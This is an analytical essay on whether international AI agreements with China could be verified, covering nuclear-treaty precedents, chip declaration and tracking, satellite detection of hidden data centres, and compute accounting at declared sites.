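# Could AI agreements with China be verified, and should that decide whether China joins an international AGI project?

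## What an agreement would have to verify, and the standard set by nuclear treaties

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Some writers propose that governments build it in one international project and ban or limit rival efforts everywhere else. Supporters of this idea have to decide whether China should be a member. China and the United States are the two leading AI powers. China would be the most likely competitor to a project that excluded it, but membership would give it access to the project's work.

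A common view is that whether China should join an international AGI project depends on verification, which means detecting whether a party is breaking an agreement. Enforcement, which is what the other parties do about a violation, is a separate matter. Washington and Beijing could each safely honour a deal if both could reliably detect a secret AGI programme in the other's country, but the deal would be worth little if neither could. On this view verification is a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change someone's position on the larger dispute.

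### China inside the project, China outside it

If China joined, its engineers would work alongside everyone else's, and each member could see what the project did with its chips, money and models. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues rated several kinds of AI agreement by whether states could verify them now and whether they could after five years of serious effort. They judged that an agreement to pool resources in a joint institution could be verified both now and after five years of such effort, because these institutions normally give members enough information to show that nobody is misusing their contributions.

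The joint staff cannot see a laboratory somewhere else, though, so membership solves only the easier part of verification. If the project comes with a ban on rivals, every member needs to be confident that no other member is secretly running a second programme. That takes rules about what happens in members' own data centres, and Harack and colleagues concluded that such rules cannot be verified today and could be only after the five years of effort.

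It is hard for a government to prove that no team anywhere in the country is working on an AI capability, because it has nothing to demonstrate, as it would if it were proving that it had the capability. Inspectors can partly overcome this because computing power is finite. The more of a country's chips they can account for, the smaller any secret programme could be. China's membership in the joint project would help a little, because China cannot use chips elsewhere once it hands them over.

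Membership also hurts a little, because Chinese and American staff would take home what they learn at the project, and a member that cheated would start from the project's methods. So membership could make a secret programme both easier to notice and quicker to finish. Which effect is larger depends on how useful the project's know-how is without its chips.

If China stays out of the project, the members will still need to know what it is building. China might sign a separate agreement to stay below some limit, which could give inspectors rights of access. If it signs nothing, the members will have only satellites, spies and trade records. Harack and colleagues think such unilateral methods can give a broad picture of another country's investment in chips and power, but conclude that they cannot reliably verify compliance with AI rules on their own.

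### Two violations and ten ways to detect them

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) provides the most usable framework. It examines how to detect two kinds of violation that someone is actively trying to hide.

One violation is an unauthorised training run. An agreement might ban training above a compute threshold, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. It might also restrict the training data or the algorithms. The other violation is an unauthorised data centre, one that is larger than the agreement allows or that its owner never declared. A cheat could commit either without the other, by running forbidden training in a declared building or by filling a secret building with chips but not yet training on them.

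Against these, Wasil and colleagues list ten methods, which they group by whose permission each one needs.

| Category | Methods | Whose consent it takes |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Nobody's |
| Access-dependent methods | Inspections of data centres, of chip factories and of AI developers | The inspected state's |
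| Hardware-dependent methods | Chip location tracking, chip-based reporting | That of the states and firms that make the chips |

If China signs nothing, the only methods sure to be available are national technical means and whatever tracking foreign manufacturers build into chips they sell in China. If China signs, whether as a member or as an outsider bound by a treaty, all ten become available.

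No single method is good enough, so Wasil and colleagues rely on overlap, with one method covering the gaps in another. Three independent methods that each have a 40% chance of catching a violation have a 78% chance between them. The combined chance is lower if the methods tend to fail together, and real concealment tends to defeat several at once. For example, a government able to keep its employees quiet can probably hide its purchases too.

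Good verification, on their account, is very likely to detect cheating, and does so before the cheat has gained any meaningful advantage. They do not say in numbers how likely or how early detection must be, but deciding whether China should join the project requires some numbers.

### How early, and how likely

Take early first. Breakout time is the time a cheating party needs to turn a violation into an important advantage. For an agreement to protect anyone,

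detection time + response time < breakout time.

Suppose a secret programme needs nine months to produce a system that matters, and the other side needs three months to agree on a response and carry it out. The other side would then have to detect the programme within six months of its start. Yearly inspections would be too infrequent, because a government could start the day after the inspectors left and go undetected for twelve months.

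The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how the agency bases the time between inspections on how long a state would need to make a weapon from the material on site. Inspections are typically one, three or twelve months apart. Critics say these intervals are out of date because enrichment is faster now than when the IAEA chose them. Any estimate of how long a state would need to build AGI is closer to a guess.

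Reliability has a standard too, and it comes from deterrence. Write G for what a government gains by cheating undetected, L for what it loses if caught, both measured against simply complying, and p for the chance that the others catch it in time. On average, cheating is worth

(1 − p)G − pL.

This is negative, and a government that weighs only gains and losses will comply, when

p > G/(G + L).

If G equals L, p must exceed 50%. The threshold rises to 75% if G is three times L, and to 90% if G is nine times L.

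*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper that models restraint in AI as a race between detection and breakout, has a condition of the same form. In its worked example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperation and falls back to 1.0 if the other side catches it advancing in secret. A detection chance of about 32% is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. This threshold is surprisingly low because the payoffs imply a gain of only about 0.7 from successful cheating, against a loss of 1.5 from being caught. With a breakout window of roughly a year, inspectors could meet the threshold even if they took 31 months on average to find a violation.

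A country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. Deterrence works on governments whose estimates of G and L match the model's. It offers little protection against a government that is reckless, desperate, or convinced that AGI is worth more than the model assumes. A standard that only deters seems too weak for a technology that might bring lasting military dominance, and the members would want a high p regardless of what deterrence requires.

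G is smaller than the full value of being first to AGI, because a secret programme gets only a chance at being first and has to beat a joint project that may have far more chips. Using the full value would push the required p towards 100%. The bigger the joint project's lead, the smaller G becomes, so it matters how much hidden capacity (undeclared chips and data centres) a cheat could assemble, as well as whether anyone would find it.

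L depends on enforcement, and the precedents are discouraging. The IAEA cannot punish anyone; it reports to the UN Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. The treaty's inspectors can visit any member state, with as little as twelve hours' notice for a challenge inspection, and they established that Syria was still using chemical weapons. The treaty's members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russian vetoes in the Security Council blocked most other penalties. L was therefore small even though detection was close to certain. China and the United States can each veto Council action, so if an AI agreement left punishment to the Council, L would be near zero for the two parties that matter most, and no detection rate would deter either of them.

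The theory adds two further complications. First, inspectors can raise false alarms as well as miss violations. Both errors matter in the mathematics of inspection games, which *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) traces to work in the 1960s on US-Soviet arms control. Inspectors who raise the alarm on thinner evidence catch more cheats but accuse more innocent parties, and a few wrong accusations between Washington and Beijing might end an agreement. Second, both countries must consent to being monitored. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, monitoring burdens each country, and each will sign only if cooperation is still better than racing despite that burden. A stable agreement therefore needs a rate of monitoring that is high enough to deter cheating and low enough for both sides to accept, and such a rate may not exist.

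### What nuclear inspectors achieved

Nuclear arms control is an obvious source of evidence that rivals can meet a standard like this. Baker reviewed three kinds of agreement: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, US-Soviet (later US-Russian) limits on missiles and warheads, and bans on nuclear tests. He found that the strongest widely used verification system in each had no known major failure. However, the sample of serious attempts to cheat is tiny, so the record is better evidence that states complied while strong systems were in place than that those systems would have caught a determined violator.

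The superpowers' first agreements, in 1972, relied on national technical means because the Soviet side feared espionage and refused to admit inspectors. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles introduced on-site inspections and continuous monitoring of a few factories. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, kept the continuous monitoring and extended inspections to long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher. To do the monitoring, teams of about thirty people lived beside missile assembly plants in the other country. They watched the perimeter and checked anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile, but they never went inside the plants.

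New START, which took effect in 2011, dropped the resident teams and allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. Baker reports that continuous monitoring had proved expensive and not very useful, while Wasil and colleagues, in their treaty case studies, suggest that greater trust may also have played a part. So few visits could work for an arsenal spread across a continent because each side also declared where its weapons were, the other side could choose which declarations to test, and satellites monitored the rest. Inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid their design, and an AI agreement would need a similar compromise between verification and secrecy.

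The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a less famous precedent but perhaps a more relevant one. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 to cap the size of underground nuclear tests, but they disagreed about how to measure explosions on each other's territory. In the experiment, Soviet scientists used their own instruments to measure an American test in Nevada, and American scientists did the same for a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. This let both governments try out the method at two of their most secret sites before either had to depend on it. They then agreed on new verification terms and ratified the treaty in 1990.

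The IAEA uses seals to monitor civilian nuclear material. Inspectors count what is in a container, then close it with a seal that carries a unique identifier and shows any tampering. If the seal is intact at the next visit, the count still stands. In their survey of methods, Wasil and colleagues treat this as the closest precedent for detailed inspection of AI hardware. The agency aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. By the formula above, that would deter a government whose gain from cheating was nine to nineteen times its loss.

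The 90 to 95% applies only to sites that a state has declared.

### What inspectors missed

Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all pursued nuclear weapons at secret sites while under IAEA inspection, and the inspectors did not notice. Iraq did some of its secret work in buildings next to declared facilities. The world learned how close Iraq had come to a weapon only after it lost the 1991 Gulf War. Negotiators had designed the original inspection system to check declared sites, partly because they assumed intelligence agencies would find and report any others.

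After Iraq, the agency drew up stronger agreements called Additional Protocols, which let inspectors visit almost any suspect location. These have done better, but Baker calls them nearly untested against secret weapons work, and he finds that the agency still depends on national intelligence services for tips on where to look. For 2021, it had not finished evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with such a protocol in force were free of undeclared activity. Under an AGI agreement, inspectors could likewise do well at declared sites but would need leads from others to find undeclared ones.

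The worst failure involved the Biological Weapons Convention, which provided for no inspections and came into force in 1975 with the Soviet Union as a party. From 1973 to 1991 it ran Biopreparat, a covert Soviet programme that employed over 50,000 people and produced anthrax and smallpox in quantity, some of it for delivery by intercontinental missile. According to Wasil and colleagues, the programme came to light because two insiders defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. Its size had not exposed it, and a secret AGI programme could probably manage with far fewer people, although it would need a great many chips.

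According to Harack and colleagues, the great powers accepted an unverified ban on biological weapons partly because they had nuclear weapons and so doubted that secret biological ones would seriously threaten them. Nobody has a comparable fallback for AGI. Harack and colleagues also offer a more pessimistic reading of the whole history, in which states have never significantly restrained a strategically important military technology that had no substitute.

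New START shows that working inspections can also stop. The two sides paused them during the pandemic, and Russia then refused to resume them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both sides said they would keep to the limits on warheads, though neither could check the other's compliance as before. The treaty expired in February 2026, as the two governments had already used its one permitted five-year extension in 2021. The inspections broke down over a dispute unrelated to missiles, and a crisis over Taiwan, for example, could disrupt an AI agreement with China in the same way.

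### China's record with inspectors

China has accepted international inspectors at civilian sites. It joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and its Additional Protocol has been in force since 2002. However, it chooses which civilian facilities to offer for inspection, because it is one of the five states that the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons. It has belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997 and hosts inspections of its chemical industry. Like the United States, it has signed but not ratified the 1996 ban on nuclear tests.

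China has never let a rival's inspectors count its nuclear weapons. It was not a party to the US-Soviet treaties, and in 2020 it declined an American invitation to three-way talks with Russia, saying its arsenal was much smaller than theirs. China has had no equivalent of the thirty Americans who lived outside a Soviet missile plant, so opening its most advanced data centres to Americans under an agreement would be new.

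China's lack of such a record counts somewhat against verification, but the Soviet Union had none either until 1987. The United States has also been reluctant. In 2001 it rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that cheats could still hide work at undeclared sites and worrying that inspections would expose its companies' secrets. Both objections would come up again in a negotiation over AI, very possibly from both sides.

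### Where chips resemble uranium, and where they don't

The comparison with nuclear weapons holds best for hardware. Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium because getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb. Advanced AI chips are a similar bottleneck because few firms can make them, and those firms depend on a small number of equipment suppliers. Large-scale training has also tended to need large sites that use a lot of power. The nuclear treaties bound governments that thoroughly distrusted each other, so distrust between Washington and Beijing does not by itself rule out an agreement.

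Baker draws "qualified optimism" from these parallels. He thinks verifying large-scale training could become about as manageable as nuclear verification, given two preparations. Engineers would have to develop ways to check chips without exposing the owner's secrets, at an acceptable price. Governments would have to set up a limited inspection system early and leave room to expand it, because every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. But the weaker systems were the ones that failed, and although the world had time to learn from the failure in Iraq, it may not have the chance to learn from one with AGI.

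The first difference from nuclear treaties is that civilian and forbidden uses are harder to tell apart. Uranium has civilian uses too, but inspectors can test a sample's enrichment and distinguish reactor fuel from bomb material. The same AI chip can serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next. Inspectors therefore learn less from finding chips than from finding highly enriched uranium, and they must also find out what the chips are doing. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that cryptographic methods could let the United States and China check this without exposing their secrets, but he doubts that today's commercial versions would survive a determined attack by either country.

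A treaty can limit warheads because each one has to be built, but the owner of a trained model can also copy it in minutes and store it anywhere, so destroying one copy does not eliminate the model. Inspectors therefore have to detect a violation before training finishes, which makes the "early" half of the standard stricter than it was for missiles.

The speed at which AI methods improve also weakens the nuclear analogy. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. Critics think the agency's thresholds are too high by a factor of two to eight, but the underlying physics does not change. A compute threshold can become outdated because the same capability takes fewer operations as algorithms improve. A training run that falls legally under the limit one year may produce the capability the limit was meant to prevent. Harack and colleagues plan for such rapid progress, and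 for training spread across many small data centres, which would also weaken the "large sites" part of the analogy.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Nuclear checks rely on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently, and no such measurement shows whether an AI system will be harmful. This objection is correct, and it counts heavily against any agreement that regulates how models behave. It is weaker against an agreement about how many chips a country has and how much training it does with them, because both can be counted.

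Counting chips, however, requires an institution to do it. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assessed whether 24 of the IAEA's tools could be applied to AI. Krawec rated a shared database of public information about AI projects as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. A full inventory of the hardware in each data centre rated low, because no central body has the power to demand one. Yet IAEA inspections rely on equivalent accounts of nuclear material. Without a hardware inventory, inspectors would have no declaration to check and no baseline for detecting missing chips.

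## Finding undeclared data centres and chips

An agreement that limits AI training needs a list of existing AI chips, a way to add new ones, and a search for chips missing from the list. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals for AI agreements and concluded that the search is the part most likely to fail. The proposals neglect the search and concentrate on controlling chips that inspectors already know about.

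### Declaring the chips that already exist

At the start of an agreement, each government would declare its AI chips and their locations, and inspectors would want independent figures to compare with the declarations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten used its data to see how many of these chips outsiders can trace. Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller firms and unknown owners.

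The chips' locations are harder to establish. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house about 15% of the total, or 3 million chips. It looked only for large sites and used only public sources, so a government that tried hard would find more.

These figures put a rough ceiling on the size of a secret data centre, since it can't hold more chips than are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. China would hold only some of those. That is still not very reassuring, because a million chips would fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

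Once a country has declared its chips, inspectors can test the declaration by sampling. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest a way to do this for chips that the United States exports. An inspector picks serial numbers at random, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If a fraction f of the declared chips has gone elsewhere, the chance that n requests include at least one missing chip is

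1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1.5% of declared chips are missing, 152 random requests give a 90% chance of picking at least one missing chip, and that number is almost the same whether the country has declared 100,000 chips or 10 million. So sampling could match the detection rate that nuclear inspectors aim for at declared sites. But it can't detect chips that were never declared, because their serial numbers aren't on the list being sampled.

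Inspectors can also visit data centres and count the chips, which Avellar and Grunewald rate as highly effective but intrusive and expensive. Inspectors can be deceived, though. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to stand in for machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Checking that the machines run would expose dummy servers, but a government could fund more sophisticated deceptions.

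### Tracking new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to control because few factories can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the most advanced high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines for the most advanced chip printing. Inspectors at the chip factories could record each chip as it left and follow it to a declared data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

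Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a system to be technically sufficient today, partly because a secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build. Its main weakness is that it needs the consent of every state with a relevant factory. It would also miss chips made before inspections began.

If tracking works, the stock of hidden chips cannot grow, so the search for undeclared chips has to succeed only once, at the start. The hidden stock would shrink slowly as chips failed. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American computing centre that replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a country with 900,000 chips would lose about 4,000 a year. Inspectors would want to see failed chips destroyed, since an owner could report a working chip as broken and move it to an undeclared site.

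After chips leave the factory, inspectors can check customs filings, shipping documents and bank records for purchases that do not match a declaration. Governments already hold many of these records, so they need no access to the buyer's premises, though they may need help from the countries the chips pass through. But documents can be false, and shell companies can hide the real buyer. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as low in effectiveness and think they work mainly against unsophisticated smugglers.

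Signal delay can be used to check a chip's location without relying on paperwork. A trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key unique to that chip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within about 200 kilometres of the server. A slow reply shows much less about where the chip is, because the signal may have taken a roundabout route.

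This method works without a visit to the data centre, but the manufacturer has to install the software and the owner has to keep the chip connected, so it can't locate a chip sitting unplugged in a warehouse. Someone who controls the network or one of the trusted servers can also distort the timings. Still, Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and cheap by industry standards. They put the cost at under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Engineers have tried a basic version on Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own version for the newer Blackwell chips. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously passed a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips.

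### Searching for what nobody declared

Satellites can photograph any country without its permission, and cooling equipment is usually what identifies a data centre in the images. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips) uses about 10 megawatts (MW) and turns nearly all of it into heat. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but its cooling towers or very large chillers look odd on something that small. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits entirely in a 12-metre container. Infrared images can help show that a building is running, but ordinary factories also give off heat.

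Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that unconcealed sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Much of the evidence for this limit comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also weak evidence that small sites are invisible, because a classifier that found half of them would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

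Electricity records can reveal a data centre that looks like an ordinary building from above, because it draws roughly the same power day and night and most commercial buildings do not. But inspectors need the utility's cooperation to get the records, and a site that generates its own power may not appear in them. Inspectors also have to distinguish a 10 MW data centre from smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, which have flat demand too. A 0.1 MW data centre uses about as much power as a mid-sized commercial customer, and the United States alone has millions of those.

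Whistleblowers can report what a building is used for, which photographs can't show. This doesn't require the host government's agreement, but insiders need a safe way to make contact and some protection afterwards. Nobody may come forward, or someone may do so only after many years, as happened with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

Finding a data centre is harder when a government is trying to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can then rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. The range is their judgement, based on evidence about concealment that they describe as thin.

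### What a hidden site could train

Suppose that each H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second and that training uses 40% of this. Then 10,000 of them perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

They would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290.

Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the American company Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum user called this really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Even so, a site at the edge of what satellites can find could have trained a model close to the frontier in under ten months.

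The required computing power is also falling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate the 290-day run would take 48 days after one year and 8 days after two. The same arithmetic works for other sizes of site:

| Site (H100-equivalents) | If nobody conceals it | Time to train a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today | The same capability after one year | After two years |
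|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Detectable | 29 days | 5 days | Under 1 day |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable | 290 days | 48 days | 8 days |
| 1,000 | Hard to tell from a hospital or hotel | 8 years | 16 months | 80 days |
| 100 | Fits in a container | 79 years | 13 years | 2 years |

These numbers hold only if efficiency keeps improving at the same rate, the gains apply equally to small sites, and the secret programme learns of every improvement. The last condition is doubtful if the best methods stay inside a few companies, but more plausible if the cheating country belongs to the joint project. Even if the secret programme's efficiency only tripled each year, the 290-day run would take 32 days after two years.

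The table also covers only the final training run. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments and generating training data. A secret programme that had to discover its own methods would therefore need many more chips than one that could copy them.

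A fixed compute threshold soon becomes outdated as training grows more efficient, but lowering it makes the rule harder to verify. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, then after two years a run of 10^26 FLOP would produce what had once taken 3.6 × 10^27. To keep banning the same capability, the threshold would have to fall from 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and a site with 1,000 H100s could then break the rule in 80 days.

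Existing proposals set very different limits on training runs. Of the four that Koopmanschap and Barten list with a specific ban on large runs, two set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, one at 10^25 and one at 10^24. A site with 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to exceed 10^27 FLOP, which would make inspection fairly easy, but that limit would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. With a limit of 10^24, a container with 100 H100s could break the rule in 290 days.

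The strictest proposal also limits further training of an existing model to 10^23 FLOP, which the same container would exceed in a month. Such limits are becoming more important. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* describes how developers now get much of their progress from work outside the initial training run, including training on another model's outputs. A cheat could start from a model somebody else had trained legally and do only the last part of the training in secret.

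### Home-made, smuggled and rented chips in China

China has less computing power to account for than the United States, and outsiders can follow some of it closely. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a site in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer. They estimated its power capacity from the number and type of cooling units in satellite images, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They think only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

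An observer using the images would also have had 20 months' notice of the site before its first building was running, though nobody was hiding it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of land clearing to October 2023. The first building was running by June 2025, when a photograph showed coloured traces left by the moving fans on its cooling towers.

Satellite images are much worse for counting chips than for finding data centres. The 90% confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so the uncertainty about this well-studied site is as large as the capacity of the biggest secret facility that Koopmanschap and Barten consider hard to rule out. Somebody would have to go inside Horinger to check a declaration of what it holds.

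Huawei's chips use power inefficiently, which makes secret sites that rely on them easier to detect. Horinger uses about 170 MW for its 81,000 H100-equivalents. At the same ratio, a secret site with 10,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips would draw about 21 MW, and one with a little under 5,000 would reach the 10 MW detection limit. Smuggled Nvidia chips could provide the same capability in a smaller building, because one B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so 4,000 B200s would replace 10,000 H100s.

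In most other respects, Chinese-made chips make verification harder. The factories that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on for tracking are mainly outside China, but those that make Huawei's chips are inside it. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes all of Huawei's high-volume chips, including its Ascend AI chips. Inspectors would need Beijing's permission to enter SMIC's plants, and no foreign seller has a record of what leaves them. SMIC also makes Huawei's phone processors, so inspectors would have to check that it was not secretly switching capacity from phones to AI. Many Ascend chips come out defective, so they would also have to check that SMIC was not recording good chips as scrap.

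Outside estimates of Huawei's output are good, but probably not good enough to reveal undeclared chips equivalent to 10,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis put shipments at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, which fits reasonably well with Cottier and Bye's estimate that roughly 1.5 million of the two main models had been sold by March 2026. About 907,000 of those were the more advanced 910C. Some 13,000 910Cs would equal 10,000 H100s. That is 1.5% of the 910Cs sold, and no estimate made from outside the factory is that precise.

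Counting memory may be a better way to find undeclared chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. While China's supply is this limited, inspectors could compare the memory it makes and imports with the number of chips it declares. This check will become less useful as the supply grows, which is a reason to start early.

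Smuggled chips make verification harder because the records of who holds them end or become false once the smuggling begins. Companies that bought chips illegally also have reason to hide them from everyone, including the Chinese government, so Beijing might sign an agreement in good faith and still submit an incomplete list. Inspectors who then found an undeclared data centre could not easily tell whether Beijing had broken the agreement or a company had hidden smuggled chips from it. An amnesty for chips declared at the start would reduce this problem, though Washington might be reluctant to forgive violations of its own export controls.

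Chips sold legally to China would come with sales records, and Nvidia could fit its chips with location checks, but large sales would also give China far more computing power from which to divert a small share. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

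Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts the total at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A search of Chinese territory would miss all of these chips. But the data centres belong to foreign firms whose governments can demand customer records without asking Beijing. Rented chips may therefore be the easiest part of China's computing power to monitor, if the host countries cooperate.

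American inspectors would have a smaller stock of chips to account for than Chinese inspectors would. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Chinese inspectors would have to notice if the United States diverted 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 1% of Colossus 2 alone, though American companies' permits and public announcements would give them more evidence.

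The gap also limits what China could gain from a secret site. Even 100,000 H100-equivalents, the most that seems plausible to hide, would be about an eleventh of Colossus 2. That limit helps protect against China winning a race to ever more capable systems, but it offers little protection if the danger is anyone outside the project reaching a fixed level of capability, because the number of chips needed to reach that level falls every year.

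## Checking what declared data centres are used for

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they still have to find out what its chips are doing. The operator has to show that the chips did only permitted work, without giving a rival the training data, the code or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without paying to train it, so neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors look through those files.

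*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job of checking a declared data centre into three parts: checking that the operator's account of its work is true, that the work obeyed the rules, and that nothing else ran on the same chips.

### One training run, checked from start to finish

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and a Chinese company has declared a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents. The company says that for 30 days the chips did nothing but train one model, which took 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

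The company keeps its code, its data and the copies of the model it saved during the run, and gives inspectors only a hash of each, which is a short string computed from the file. Nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash, but a different file would produce a different hash. This commits the company to one account of the run before it learns which parts inspectors will check.

Inspectors also need a record that the company did not write. Devices called network taps could log a random sample of the data passing between chips. Alternatively, the chips could keep their own logs and sign them with secret keys built in at the factory.

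Inspectors then choose parts of the run at random and repeat them on a computer that both governments trust. The computer loads a saved copy of the model, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the next saved copy. Inspectors must accept small differences, because AI chips don't always give the same answer twice. The computer can also test whether the model and its data meet the agreement's rules, and it only needs to release a pass or a fail.

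Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the work. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if 0.1% of an operator's records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The calculation assumes that a check always exposes a false record. But an operator might be able to fabricate a training history that passes, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for this as an unsolved problem.

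Re-running can only test work that the company declared. To find undeclared work, inspectors have to account for all the computing power the site could have supplied. Avellar and Grunewald give a simple formula for doing this with cloud providers' records:

FLOP used = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. At 40%, the 10,000 chips would perform 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, which is 2.4 × 10^24 more than the company declared. The difference is more than twice the strictest limit in existing proposals. But the company could explain the whole difference by saying its chips ran at 31% of peak speed, as they might in a badly tuned run. Logs and bills could show whether this was true if an independent cloud provider kept them. If the operator itself may be cheating, inspectors need their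 own measurements.

### What a power sensor can reveal

Computation uses electricity, which inspectors can measure without trusting the chip. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) works out how much hidden computation a power meter could rule out. But the energy used per operation depends on the type of arithmetic and the data, both of which the operator controls. The same reading could therefore come from a small number of energy-intensive operations or a larger number that use less energy each.

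An analysis using measurements from Nvidia's A100 chips found that, in the worst case, a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because some arithmetic runs faster than the declared kind. This is an upper bound that a cheat might not be able to reach, although one schedule constructed for the analysis hid at least 41%. The bound fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions, which included letting inspectors re-run the declared work.

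A 5.9% margin of error is large in a big data centre. If it applied to whole sites, it would leave room to hide about 4,800 H100-equivalents at Huawei's Horinger site and over 65,000 at Colossus 2 in the United States. Those 65,000 could perform 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks. China would therefore have more reason than the United States to worry about this margin.

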